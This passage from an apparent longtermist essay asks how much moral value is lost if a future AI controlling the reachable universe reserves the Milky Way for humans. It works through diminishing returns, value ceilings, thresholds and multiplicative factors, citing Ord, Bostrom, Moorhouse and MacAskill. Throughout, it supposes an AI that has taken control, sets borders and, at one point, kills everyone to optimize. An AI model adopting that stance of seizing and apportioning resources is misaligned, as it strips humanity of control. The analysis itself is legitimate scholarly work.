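Distant galaxies could help with a computation by sending back results from where they are. They would have to finish within about 150 billion years, before expansion isolated them, while the universe was still fairly warm. If computation takes much less energy in a colder universe, Ord thinks even a billion galaxies working to this deadline might contribute only about as much as a single galaxy could 500 billion years from now. One cluster may therefore do nearly all the computation for a connected project, and the AI's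 freedom to choose that cluster matters more than the number of galaxies outside it.

This applies if only the largest project counts. If a separate project in every cluster adds its own value, Bostrom's argument about galaxies applies to clusters, and setting aside the preserve again loses only a tiny fraction of the total value.

### Diminishing returns and ceilings on value

Suppose that moral value rises as some power k of the resources devoted to it, and that the human domain contributes nothing. For a small share, the loss is:

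fractional loss = 1 − (1 − s)^k ≈ ks

If k = 0.5, quadrupling resources doubles their value, and reserving the Milky Way loses half a billionth of the total value. If value has a ceiling that a few galaxies could nearly reach, reserving the Milky Way loses almost none of it.

If the ceiling on value is low enough, the human domain could produce most of the value by itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with very little suffering among other creatures. In one example, they suppose that under theories with a ceiling, this future has 0.8 of the value of the best possible one. If people achieved it in a reserve of one star, everything else in the 20 billion reachable galaxies could add at most 0.2. Optimizing the rest would then be harder to justify than the reserve.

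Moorhouse and MacAskill think few plausible theories work this way. The most natural ceiling would apply to the value of the whole universe, which is probably much larger than the part anyone on Earth can reach and may contain many other civilizations. Humanity could move only a tiny distance along the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so the loss is again about s(1 − e).

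A ceiling on the value of humanity's own contribution would avoid this. But a person who accepted it could prefer one plan to another even if the other was at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value, which is hard to reconcile with caring about how good the universe is.

A small share of resources can also cause a large loss of value if it is devoted to suffering. Suppose that good and bad things have separate ceilings of the same size, and that one star's worth of either goes more than halfway to its ceiling. Suppose also that a civilization fills all 10^22 stars and devotes one of them to suffering, which is the same share as four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth. The good is then almost at its ceiling, but the suffering around that one star cancels more than half of it.

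On this theory, if people treated animals or digital minds badly enough, even in a reserve the size of the Solar System, most of the value of the universe could be lost. The same standard would apply to the optimized remainder, where the AI would have to prevent almost all suffering around 10^22 stars. The size of the reserve would hardly matter, but people would have a strong reason to ban cruelty inside it, and the AI would have a strong reason to insist on the ban before agreeing to a border.

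Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling would remove this sensitivity. But then, if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled several million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a universe no better than extinction into one close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably find this strange too.

### Increasing returns and thresholds

If value grows faster than resources, k is greater than 1 and the loss exceeds the share, but usually not by much. With k = 2, reserving the Milky Way loses two billionths of the value. For the loss to reach 1 percent, k would have to be about 10 million. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such theories aside as very implausible, because anyone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

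Losing a small share of resources could do more damage if the AI has a project that is worth nothing below some minimum share. If nobody knows the minimum, and every figure from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, losing the Milky Way has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the project. The expected loss is then a billionth of the project's value, as in the additive case. The exception is a goal that demands completeness, such as a universe in which nothing is left unoptimized, because even a reserve around Earth would then lose everything.

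Some thresholds would favor the preserve. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so that failing on one ruins the whole. They give an example with six factors:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02

The factors average 0.78, but because they are multiplied together, the single low score removes almost all the value. If the treatment of people who already exist is one of these factors, an AI that killed everyone to optimize the last galaxy might reduce the value of all the others. If sparing people raised that factor from 0.03 to 0.9, the total would be 30 times larger, and keeping the Milky Way for people would be worth far more than the billionth of the starlight it used.
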